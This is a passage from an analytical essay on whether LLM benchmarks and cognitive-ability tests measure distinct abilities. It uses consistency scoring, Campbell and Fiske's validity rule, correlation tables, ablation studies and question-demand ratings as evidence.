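*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the spread of scores can depend on the scoring rule. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers had each model answer every question six times and used the results to estimate three scores: the share of questions the model gets right on a single try; the share of groups in which at least one of 16 answers (four to each variant) is right;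 and the strictest, the share of groups in which all 16 are right.

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100.0% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100.0% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100.0% | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These are the five best of the 18 models in the main comparison by the strictest score. On the most lenient score they are all tied, as are nine of the other thirteen. On a single try the top five span 2.2 points, but when all 16 answers have to be right they span almost 12 points and average 85.8%. Even rare mistakes lower this last score, because a single one is enough to fail a whole group of questions.

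Requiring consistency therefore restores some of the variation between models that a correlation needs, but less than the wider spread suggests, because the 95% intervals also widen, from about ±1.6 points on a single try to between ±4 and ±6 points. Relative to its uncertainty, the gap between the top and bottom of the five models grows by only about half. A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau would gain even less, because the order of the models hardly changes, except that two tied models separate.

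The stricter score can also magnify differences unrelated to the ability of interest. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, and Kelly and colleagues calculate that these refusals lowered its score for full consistency from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a correlation with an ability test, those 4.4 points would count as a difference in ability.

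## Whether tests of different abilities can be told apart

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so a high correlation is not enough to support the fourth premise, that the link between an ability test and a benchmark is specific. Psychologists have a standard check for specificity, and most groups of tests fail it in the published scores of language models.

### Campbell and Fiske's rule

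In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure different abilities. Two tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns gives the example of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH correlated as strongly with a geography quiz as with FrontierMath, the scores would not be evidence of a distinct mathematical ability rather than general benchmark performance.

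Campbell and Fiske's strictest requirement is that tests of one ability in different formats correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities in the same format. Format matters because some models handle multiple choice better than others, which alone can make two multiple-choice tests correlate.

Suppose that ability accounts for a share *a* of the variance in each score and format for a share *f*, that the two abilities correlate at ρ, and that format effects are unrelated to the abilities and to one another. The expected correlations are

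same ability, different formats: *a*

different abilities, same format: ρ × *a* + *f*.

The tests pass if *a* × (1 − ρ) is larger than *f*. With *a* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1 and abilities that correlate at 0.5, the two correlations are 0.70 and 0.45, so the tests pass clearly. If the abilities correlate at 0.9, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.73, and the tests fail even though each measures the right ability. When abilities are as closely related as they seem to be in language models, a small effect of format is enough to hide the difference between them. A failure therefore means that these tests can't show that the two abilities are different, though they may still be.

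### Four kinds of test in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac published all the correlations between their 12 tests, three for each of four abilities, so the rule can be applied to them. The table gives the average correlation between tests for each pair of labels. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the averages for tests that share a label.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Subject knowledge |
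|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading and writing | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Subject knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

An ability passes if its diagonal value is the highest in its row. Only subject knowledge passes, and its three tests all consist of MMLU questions, so they share a format and a source as well as an ability. The fluid-reasoning tests do worst because they correlate less with one another than with tests of any other ability.

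Correcting for unreliability raises the average for fluid reasoning to only 0.61, which is still below its correlation with subject knowledge, now 0.81. For quantitative knowledge, the average exceeds the correlation with subject knowledge only after the correction, and only slightly (0.80 against 0.79).

The effect of format may be visible in two of the fluid-reasoning tests, which Ilić and Gignac both class as quantitative reasoning. MMLU's elementary mathematics questions are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out its answer. Scores on these two tests correlate at 0.62. Scores on the MMLU mathematics questions correlate slightly more strongly, at 0.68, with scores on multiple-choice questions about health.

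The lowest correlation in the collection is between two sets of questions from the same MMLU subject. Ilić and Gignac divided the elementary mathematics questions into 51 that seemed to require reasoning and 41 that seemed to require knowledge. The two sets correlate at only 0.35, or 0.44 after correcting for unreliability. This could mean that reasoning and knowledge are distinct in models, but then GSM8K should correlate more strongly with the reasoning questions, and it correlates at 0.62 with both sets. Luck probably explains some of the disagreement, because the average model got only 33% of one set and 31% of the other right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

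### Different labels for the same dataset

The worst failure in the table is partly due to how HellaSwag is labelled. It is classed there as a fluid-reasoning test, but it correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, and below 0.6 with the other two fluid-reasoning tests. In one HellaSwag question, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the right continuation is that she gets it wet and it runs off again. Answering could involve reasoning, reading or knowing about dogs.

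Other researchers have chosen different labels. For example, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put HellaSwag under common-sense reasoning in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* The table compares the labels that four studies gave to six datasets. The labels for Burnell and colleagues are taken from Kearns's list.

| Dataset | Ilić and Gignac | Burnell and colleagues | Momentè and colleagues | Zan and colleagues |
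|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Fluid reasoning | Domain knowledge | – | Common-sense reasoning |
| WinoGrande | Reading and writing | – | Common-sense reasoning | – |
| GSM8K | Fluid reasoning | Mathematical reasoning | – | Mathematical reasoning |
| OpenBookQA | – | Common-sense reasoning | – | Understanding |
| Natural Questions | – | Comprehension | – | Knowledge |
| Social IQa | – | – | Social common sense | Common-sense reasoning |

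A high correlation between two tests can count for or against them, depending on which abilities they are said to measure. HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate at 0.95. If HellaSwag is said to measure fluid reasoning and WinoGrande reading, that correlation is a failure of discriminant validity. If both are said to measure common sense, it is strong evidence of convergent validity, because neither test correlates above 0.91 with any of the other ten.

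Better labels solve only part of the problem. If we regroup the 12 tests into common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), mathematics (five tests), and history and other subjects (five tests), the common-sense group now passes. But the mathematics tests correlate at 0.64 on average with one another and at 0.68 with the history and subject tests, and both averages are about 0.75 after correcting for unreliability. This grouping was chosen with the correlations in view, which should make passing easier, yet it still gives no sign of a separate mathematical ability in these models.

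Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure, so it isn't surprising that researchers choose different labels. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About half of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, though for some this was only an argument that the tasks resemble real use. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with existing ones for similar abilities, which is the minimum needed for convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures depend on reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately.

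The review also reports that around four in ten benchmarks reuse material from earlier ones, so two tests of "reasoning" might correlate because they share some questions rather than because they measure the same ability. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to test, such as following the required answer format. A researcher could then estimate how much of a correlation comes from format.

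### EQ-Bench and MMLU

Emotional intelligence should be easier to distinguish from academic knowledge than reading is. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) introduced the dialogue-rating test that the nine-model study uses, originally with 60 dialogues. In one, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that his words can shatter lives. Suppose a model rates Brandon's feelings as 6 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 7 for confident and 7 for dismissive. The program rescales the ratings to add up to 10, giving 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, and compares them with the reference answers of 1, 0, 4 and 5. The differences add up to 4, so the model scores 10 − 4 = 6.

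EQ-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with MMLU scores across the 16 models for which Paech's tables give both. The models' MMLU scores range from 27% to 86%. Without the best and worst models, the correlation is still 0.94.

Studies of people disagree about whether emotional intelligence correlates with general intelligence at all. Paech expected the two to correlate closely in language models, because nearly all models have similar architectures and learn from similarly broad collections of text. He takes the result as confirmation, arguing that understanding a tense dialogue requires much of the same reasoning as other difficult tasks, and suggests that EQ-Bench can serve as a quick measure of a model's general ability.

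A less generous interpretation is that EQ-Bench doesn't measure a separate ability. We can't tell from the correlation with MMLU which interpretation is right, because we would expect a high value under both. Either way, we can't use the correlation to work out what MMLU requires. If we did, the value of 0.97 would lead us to conclude that emotional intelligence is central to answering questions about college chemistry.

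A second test of emotional intelligence would provide better evidence, because EQ-Bench should agree with it if both measure the ability to understand emotions. SECEU, an earlier test, also uses ratings of four emotions, but its correlation with EQ-Bench is only 0.22 across the nine models that took both. The 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.77, so the true correlation could be fairly high.

Paech blames SECEU for the disagreement, with some justification. Its reference answers are averages of ordinary people's answers, which may make it hard to recognise a model that is better than average. It also requires the four ratings to add up to 10, which is difficult for models that are bad at arithmetic, and it placed two weak early OpenAI models at or above the human average. But if SECEU is that flawed, there is no good test of the same ability to compare EQ-Bench with. Paech also argues that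 EQ-Bench correlates better than SECEU with standard benchmarks, which he considers desirable in a test. That makes sense for a measure of general ability. It makes less sense for a measure of emotional intelligence in particular, because a high correlation makes the test hard to distinguish from the others.

Momentè and colleagues used a later version with 171 questions, and its Pearson correlation with MMLU across their nine models is 0.72 (Kendall's tau is 0.39). This lower correlation is only weak evidence that the longer version measures something more distinct. Their models differ only about half as much on MMLU as Paech's do, and this narrower range alone would be expected to lower the correlation from 0.97 to about 0.90, which is within the 95% interval for 0.72 (0.12 to 0.94).

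Models with special training could provide more informative evidence. SynthIA-70B, a version of Llama 2 70B fine-tuned for role-play, scored 54.8 on EQ-Bench, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary chat version. Paech suggests that such training may be an effective way to raise emotional intelligence. But another release of SynthIA scored only 50.0, although it beat the chat version on MMLU by 70% to 63%. EQ-Bench scores vary by about 3% when the test is repeated, or roughly 1.5 points here, so neither EQ-Bench difference means much.

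*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 200 questions on understanding emotions and 200 on applying that understanding, for instance to decide what to say to a relative who asks for money you can't spare. All the models scored lower on understanding, partly because an answer counted as correct only if it named both the emotion and its cause. EQ-Bench covers only understanding. If it measures that ability, it should correlate more with EmoBench's understanding questions than with the application questions, and more with either than with MMLU.

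### Theory of mind and judgement in SimpleToM

Applying the full rule requires at least two tests of each ability. The nine-model study has only one test per ability, but two of its socio-emotional scores come from the same dataset, SimpleToM. In one SimpleToM story, Mary picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. The model answers three questions: whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the problem, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Momentè and colleagues used the awareness question to measure theory of mind and combined the other two to measure attribution and judgement.

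The two scores put 13 pairs of models in the same order and 23 in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.28. With nine models this isn't significant (p = 0.36), so the true correlation could be zero or moderately positive. Both scores come from the same stories and similar questions, so we would expect them to correlate even if the abilities were only loosely related, but there is no sign of strong agreement.

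Whether this is a problem again depends on the labels. If theory of mind and attribution are separate abilities, as in the list of 16, a low correlation is acceptable. But predicting what someone with a false belief will do is also the standard test of theory of mind in children, and here that question counts towards attribution. If both scores are supposed to reflect theory of mind, a low correlation means they fail to converge. Yuling Gu and colleagues designed SimpleToM to expose a gap between working out what people know and applying that knowledge, so a weak relationship would not surprise them.

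The attribution questions have two possible answers, so guessing should give about 0.50, yet eight of the nine models scored between 0.26 and 0.48. These models appear to make a consistent mistake, perhaps by assuming that Mary knows what the reader knows. OLMo-2-7B had the highest attribution score, 0.58, but the lowest MMLU score of the nine. It may have come first because it was closer to guessing and so avoided the mistake. If so, a higher attribution score doesn't mean better judgement, and the score's correlation with theory of mind is hard to interpret.

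A cruder version of the rule compares the two groups of abilities as a whole. The six executive tests have an average tau of 0.42 with one another and 0.16 with the five socio-emotional tests, so they pass. The socio-emotional tests fail because their average tau with one another is only 0.07, below that 0.16. They still fail without the two most doubtful tests, attribution and social common sense, since the other three average 0.26 with one another and 0.38 with the executive tests.

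The two most highly correlated of the 11 ability tests, logical reasoning and pragmatics, also come from different groups, executive functions and socio-emotional skills. They order all but one of the 36 pairs of models the same way, a tau of 0.94. Any benchmark that correlates with one will correlate almost equally with the other, so we can't tell from these scores whether MMLU requires logic or an understanding of what speakers mean. Format may account for some of the agreement, because both tests are multiple-choice and both count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Knowing which group a test belongs to is of little help in predicting which other tests its scores will correlate with in these models.

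### Clusters of benchmarks

Zan and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They sorted 37 benchmarks into 11 human abilities and then checked whether benchmarks for the same ability ranked models alike. For each pair of benchmarks they calculated a rank correlation *r* and turned it into a distance,

distance = √(2 × (1 − *r*)),

which is 0 for identical rankings and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. A program then repeatedly merged the closest benchmarks or groups of benchmarks into clusters. Because size has such a strong effect on scores, the main analysis covers only the 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

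Some human categories held together well:

- **Examinations.** All six benchmarks fell into one cluster, and the correlations between five of them were above 0.7. Since they include tests in both Chinese and English, they don't agree merely because they share a language.
- **Mathematics.** GSM8K and MATH correlated at 0.86.
- **Programming.** The two benchmarks correlated at 0.78.

Benchmarks in other categories were less closely related. The three summarisation benchmarks fell into three different clusters, and the four knowledge benchmarks into two. The two multilingual benchmarks correlated at only 0.26.

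Momentè and colleagues use Social IQa to measure social common sense. Zan and colleagues classed it as common-sense reasoning, but its correlations with HellaSwag and PIQA, the other two benchmarks in that class, were only 0.20 and 0.06. In the nine-model study, it has a tau of −0.48 with WinoGrande and correlates negatively with all the other benchmarks and games. Because its correlations were also weak in Zan and colleagues' study, these negative results are probably not just due to having so few models. Social IQa doesn't seem to measure common sense in the same way as the other tests, though it could measure a social ability that they don't cover.

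Zan and colleagues conclude that human categories can describe some abilities of small models, and that abilities which are related in people can be almost unrelated in models. Their evidence for the comparison with people is weak because they took their categories from surveys of benchmarks and the benchmarks' descriptions, and did not give the tests to people. If three summarisation benchmarks rank models differently, they might rank people differently too. Summaries are usually scored by how many words they share with a human summary, and this could also produce inconsistent rankings of models that summarise equally well.

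Their method is also much better at testing convergence than discrimination. When they repeated the analysis on 30 models with between 10 and 20 billion parameters, the largest cluster contained 34 of the 52 sets of scores. No human category in the study has more than six benchmarks, so the cluster must mix several categories, even if some of the 34 are scores on parts of a benchmark. Two mathematics benchmarks in such a cluster have converged, but they may be just as close to benchmarks for examinations or reading.

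The clusters also changed with model size. Knowledge benchmarks grouped together in the larger models, while understanding benchmarks separated. Zan and colleagues interpret this as abilities appearing and disappearing as models grow. But the two analyses used different models, and with only 30 of them, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Small chance differences in correlation can move a benchmark from one cluster to another, so the change would be more convincing if it appeared in a second sample of models of each size.

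### Matched pairs in NeuroCognition

Matching a test to a benchmark that seems to require the same ability checks the fourth premise more directly. The table shows the correlations for the three matched pairs from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* alongside the overall correlation, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of models.

| NeuroCognition test | Benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
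|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (pictures) | ARC-AGI 2 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Spatial Working Memory (hard, text) | Long HotPotQA | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting (hard, text) | LLM Task Interference | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |
| Average of all three tests | Average of 11 benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |

Long HotPotQA presents a passage one word per turn, so a model has to find information scattered across a long conversation. Its scores correlate only moderately with those on Spatial Working Memory. Haznitrama and colleagues think this is because Long HotPotQA asks a single question at the end, whereas the memory test requires a new decision after every turn. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the two tests were not closely matched.

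Two of the three matched pairs correlate less strongly than the overall averages do. This alone doesn't show that the links are unspecific, because an average of many tests is more reliable than a single test and so tends to correlate better. A fairer test would compare matched pairs with mismatched ones, such as card sorting and ARC-AGI 2.

Only the abstract-reasoning test shows signs of both kinds of validity, since it correlates with ARC-AGI 2 and is almost unrelated to the average of the 11 benchmarks. But with six models, the interval for its correlation with ARC-AGI 2 extends down to 0.20, so the link could be much weaker than it looks. The claim that games require something MMLU doesn't is based on working memory, for which the matched correlation of 0.43 can't be distinguished from zero.

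## From differences between models to what happens inside one

Suppose a larger study found that working memory predicted models' scores on Taboo but not on MMLU, and that neither model size nor shared ancestry could explain the link. The finding would still describe differences across a set of models. To conclude that Taboo draws on working memory, we also need the sixth premise, that differences between models describe what happens inside each one. Psychologists have long argued about the same inference in people.

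### Factors and individuals

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden examined this step in 2003. They asked what it means to say that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. A standard factor model gives each person one fixed value of intelligence, and researchers estimate the effect of that value only by comparing people. The model therefore supports the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would probably have scored lower, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent.

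Platform shoes make Einstein taller, and they let him reach a high shelf just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. When Einstein continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out rules and adds, but general intelligence does nothing at any step. Someone else with the same intelligence might solve the problem in a different way.

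Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't cause anything unless it acts within each person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) restates the original position that differences in the variable may cause differences in scores, even if the variable has no causal role in any individual. He credits Weinberger with making clear how strong the assumptions behind latent-variable models are. Whoever is right, the outcome for benchmarks is much the same, because a factor computed across models either needs further evidence before we can call it a cause or is a cause only of differences between models.

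Peter Molenaar made a related argument using the concept of ergodicity. As Hamaker and Schuurman explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025), results from many people at one time carry over to one person over time only if everyone follows the same process, with the same average and the same correlations (homogeneity), and that process does not change over time (stationarity). *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* uses smoking to illustrate how demanding these conditions are: if smoking were ergodic, everybody in a population where 20% of people smoke would smoke for 20% of their life.

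Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that comparisons between people provide no information about the individual except on rare occasions, which is probably too strong. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine tasks of memory and speed, including a 3-back task, on about 100 days each. The general factor was much weaker in one person's day-to-day scores than in the differences between people, and individuals' patterns also differed from one another. But working memory contributed the largest share of the common variance at both levels, so the two were at least partly related.

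Other correlations can change sign within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes a study by Fisher and colleagues in which people who were more fearful also avoided more. But within some individuals, fear and avoidance were unrelated over time, and a few people tended to approach a situation when they were more afraid.

Following one person over time doesn't reveal what a task requires either. Daily scores can correlate only through things that change from day to day, such as tiredness. If someone's working memory were equally good every day, it would contribute nothing to those correlations, even if the person used it in every task. To find out what a task requires, a researcher has to change either the ability or the task. Abilities are hard to change in people, but researchers can change a language model's parameters directly, which is the closest they can come to changing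 an ability itself.

### A trade-off that model size hides

In a hypothetical set of four models of different sizes, the larger models are better at both memory and law. Each model also has limited capacity, so fine-tuning it on legal texts raises its law score by 6 points and lowers its memory score by 6.

| Model | Memory before | Law before | Memory after | Law after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 33 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
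| B | 42 | 48 | 36 | 54 |
| C | 57 | 63 | 51 | 69 |
| D (largest) | 78 | 72 | 72 | 78 |

Within each of the four models, a gain in memory comes with a loss in law, and vice versa. Across the models, however, the two scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 both before and after fine-tuning. Anyone who saw only one set of scores would suppose that the legal benchmark draws on memory, or at least that the two skills go together. A partial correlation controlling for model size could reveal the trade-off here, but only because the models also happen to differ in how they divide their capacity.

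Burnell and colleagues' data include a milder, real example. Reasoning and language modelling are positively correlated across the models they studied, but extra training to follow instructions seems to have made the smaller InstructGPT models worse at language modelling and no better at reasoning.

One could reply that language models are much more alike than people are. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network, and they learn by predicting the next word in largely the same text. A process in one model therefore probably exists in the others, so a pattern across models should be evidence about what happens inside each one.

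The invented models are a counterexample. They all have exactly the same trade-off, but the correlation is still misleading because their average levels differ. Hamaker and Schuurman give a similar example in which a drink reduces anxiety by the same amount in everyone studied, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. A shared architecture might guarantee that models work in the same way, but homogeneity also requires equal averages, and researchers deliberately choose models whose averages differ.

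Real models with similar architectures may work differently. When Hu and Lewis looked inside two models doing the n-back task, they found that one had a component that concentrated on the correct earlier letter. The other model, which scored higher, had no comparable component.

The reply works better as a defence of negative findings. If a benchmark depends heavily on an ability, and models differ widely in that ability, their benchmark scores should usually correlate with it. A reliable correlation near zero is therefore a reason to doubt that the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, unless something such as a trade-off has hidden the relationship.

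### Disabling abilities in Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to weaken one ability at a time inside a model. They defined ten abilities, drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and followed four steps:

1. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each ability.
2. For each set of questions, they estimated how much every parameter of the model mattered:

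   importance = |gradient × parameter|.

   The gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as the parameter changes. Setting a parameter to zero changes it by its whole value, so the product estimates the effect on the error. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1.
3. They set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero. They did this only in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, and left alone the attention layers, which connect different parts of the text.
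4. They ran the original model and the ten damaged versions on ten benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

   impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing).

On a four-option benchmark, a fall from 70% to 61% would give an impact of 9/45, or 0.20. An impact of 1 would mean the damaged model did no better than guessing.

The table describes each ability and gives the impact of disabling it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four of the benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and NQ-Open has factual questions without answer options.

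| Disabled ability | What its questions require | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Completing "A is to B as C is to ..." | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Common-sense and causal reasoning | Finding the likely cause or effect of an everyday event | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.273 |
| Contextual recall | Finding details in a short passage | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.149 |
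| Deductive reasoning | Drawing the conclusion that premises entail | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Inductive reasoning | Continuing a pattern | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.168 |
| Long-term knowledge | Recalling facts that the question doesn't provide | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.266 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Solving word problems with numbers | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.227 |
| Semantic relationships | Working out how people or things are related | 0.087 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.328 |
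| Spatial reasoning | Working out positions and shapes | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.130 |
| Temporal reasoning | Ordering events in time | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.094 | 0.243 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that every benchmark relies on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can rely on different ones. The two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, had the largest losses, which the researchers take as a sign that programming requires a broad range of skills.

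This is the right kind of evidence for the sixth premise because it comes from changing a model and measuring its scores. It doesn't test the main claim of the nine-model study, because the ten benchmarks include neither MMLU nor any dialogue game. Of the ten abilities, contextual recall is the closest to working memory.

### Whether the damage is specific

Some of the results are odd. Disabling quantitative reasoning hurts performance on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K less than disabling knowledge, analogies or any of three other abilities. Disabling common-sense reasoning is one of the two least harmful changes for CommonsenseQA. On NQ-Open, disabling spatial reasoning hurts performance more than disabling long-term knowledge. Kim and colleagues take mismatches like these as evidence that the benchmarks' labels are misleading. But the mismatches could also arise because the labels on the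 disabled parameters are wrong.

All ten sets of questions are multiple-choice, so parameters that help with reading a question and choosing an option could rank high in every set. Disabling them would harm almost everything a little, which roughly matches the results, since 95 of the 100 impact scores are positive. On the programming benchmark MBPP, every ability has an impact between 0.092 and 0.132. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, so general damage could lower programming scores the most, even if programming doesn't require more abilities than other tasks.

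Disabling the same number of randomly chosen MLP parameters, or those that matter most for questions unrelated to the ten abilities, would help to separate these explanations. Kim and colleagues report no such control. Another check would be to give each damaged model all ten sets of questions. If disabling the parameters linked to quantitative reasoning didn't lower scores on the quantitative questions more than on the others, the method would not have isolated that ability.

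They also asked ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, to say which ability each question in a sample required. The volunteers chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time overall, and 74% of the time for the least recognisable ability. This is good evidence that people generally recognise the intended abilities in the questions, but it doesn't show that the most important parameters are specific to the ability.

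The questions may also vary in quality. In one example that the researchers gave o4-mini to imitate, Alice is Bob's mother, Bob is Charlie's teacher, and the answer wrongly marked as correct is that Alice is Charlie's grandmother.

The other check showed that disabling MLP parameters leaves a model fluent. Disabling the top 1.024% of all parameters for contextual recall, including attention parameters, cut the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 10.2%, while disabling only MLP parameters cut it to 73.5%. One problem asked how many minutes a woman walks over five days if she walks for 5 minutes in each hour of an 8-hour working day. The original model correctly answered 200. A model with disabled MLP parameters wrote an orderly solution but answered 12,000, and one with damage to all layers produced endless sums. A disabled ability can't be shown to have a specific effect if the whole model collapses,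 but avoiding collapse doesn't prove that the effect is specific. Disabling the MLP parameters for quantitative reasoning lowered the GSM8K score to 74.2%, a slightly smaller drop than disabling those for contextual recall caused.

The published figures are also inconsistent. On NQ-Open, the model scored 17.9% before losing contextual recall and 12.0% afterwards. The formula gives an impact of 0.33, but the listed impact is 0.088. For GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049, but the listed impact is 0.072.

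The problem is worse for the finding that some abilities hurt performance on certain benchmarks. Kim and colleagues say that disabling knowledge and two other abilities raised accuracy on LogiQA, a logic benchmark, by 1 to 2 percentage points. But the most negative impact they list for LogiQA is −0.0098, which under the formula represents a gain of at most 0.7 points. The negative impacts on WinoGrande are −0.0016, a gain of at most about one question in 1,267. These gains may well be noise, so they are poor evidence of a trade-off inside the model.

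Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to see whether the models had similar profiles. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.64, and they regard anything above 0.5 as broadly consistent. But under their formula, two profiles of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity above 0.8. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that the three models depend on the same abilities, even though all three are transformers of nearly the same size.

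The impact scores also allow a rough test of whether patterns across models match patterns within one. Across the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied, HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores correlated at 0.95, higher than WinoGrande's correlation with any other test. If this were because the two benchmarks require the same abilities, disabling an ability that lowers performance on one should also lower performance on the other. Yet across the ten abilities, the impacts on the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.24. This result does not support inferring the structure of one model from differences between many, though with only ten abilities and doubtful measurements, it is far from refuting that approach.

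### Rating the demands of each question

Another way to study a single model is to see which questions it gets wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which reflects how unlikely a model is to have seen a similar question, and volume, which reflects how long the question takes a competent person. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. Zhou and colleagues did not include a scale for working memory because they think the concept is not very insightful when applied to AI.

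Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and three example questions for each level. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters had all helped write the study, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would understand the scales the same way.

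In the final version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a rule of thumb meant to make the levels comparable. About one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. They haven't calibrated the scales on people, and the rule doesn't fit one of their examples. They suggest that the standard false-belief task may be level 4 for modelling minds, but far more than one person in a thousand can do it.

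To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers work out how its success falls as the demand rises:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − demand))),

where k sets how steep the fall is. When demand equals ability, the probability is 0.5. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. If k were 1, it would have a 79% chance of success at level 3 and a 33% chance at level 5.

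Most questions make several demands, so for each level the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. For natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. They fit the curve to the share of correct answers at each level. They add an artificial point, zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. This point matters most for strong models, which still answer many level-5 questions correctly.

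Unlike a factor score, the result depends on only one model's answers. It also depends less on the mix of questions. Repeating the 699 hardest natural-science questions 500 times would lower Llama's accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

Although the curve describes a single model, it still relies on a correlation, across questions rather than models. In this collection, questions that demand more logic also tend to demand more abstraction, with a correlation above 0.8. The rule for choosing questions excludes those where abstraction is rated higher than logic but keeps those where the two are equal. A model that fails questions rated 4 on both may lack either ability, or may do worse on hard questions of any kind. Some scales also have little data. Only about 300 questions contribute to the scale for modelling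 minds, on which reasoning models did surprisingly well, and the researchers advise caution about that result.

The ratings also give a profile of each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to a demand if its questions' levels on that demand have an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, is supposed to test knowledge and reasoning, but by these criteria it is sensitive only to knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine and law. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive to everything it was supposed to measure and low in other demands.

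MMLU-Pro may still require reasoning. A benchmark on which every question required level-4 logic would draw heavily on logic but fail the sensitivity test, because the standard deviation of the required levels would be zero. The test is useful for deciding whether a benchmark can measure differences in an ability. The average level indicates whether answering the questions requires that ability.

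### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 demand ratings and the rating for guessing. They measured each predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

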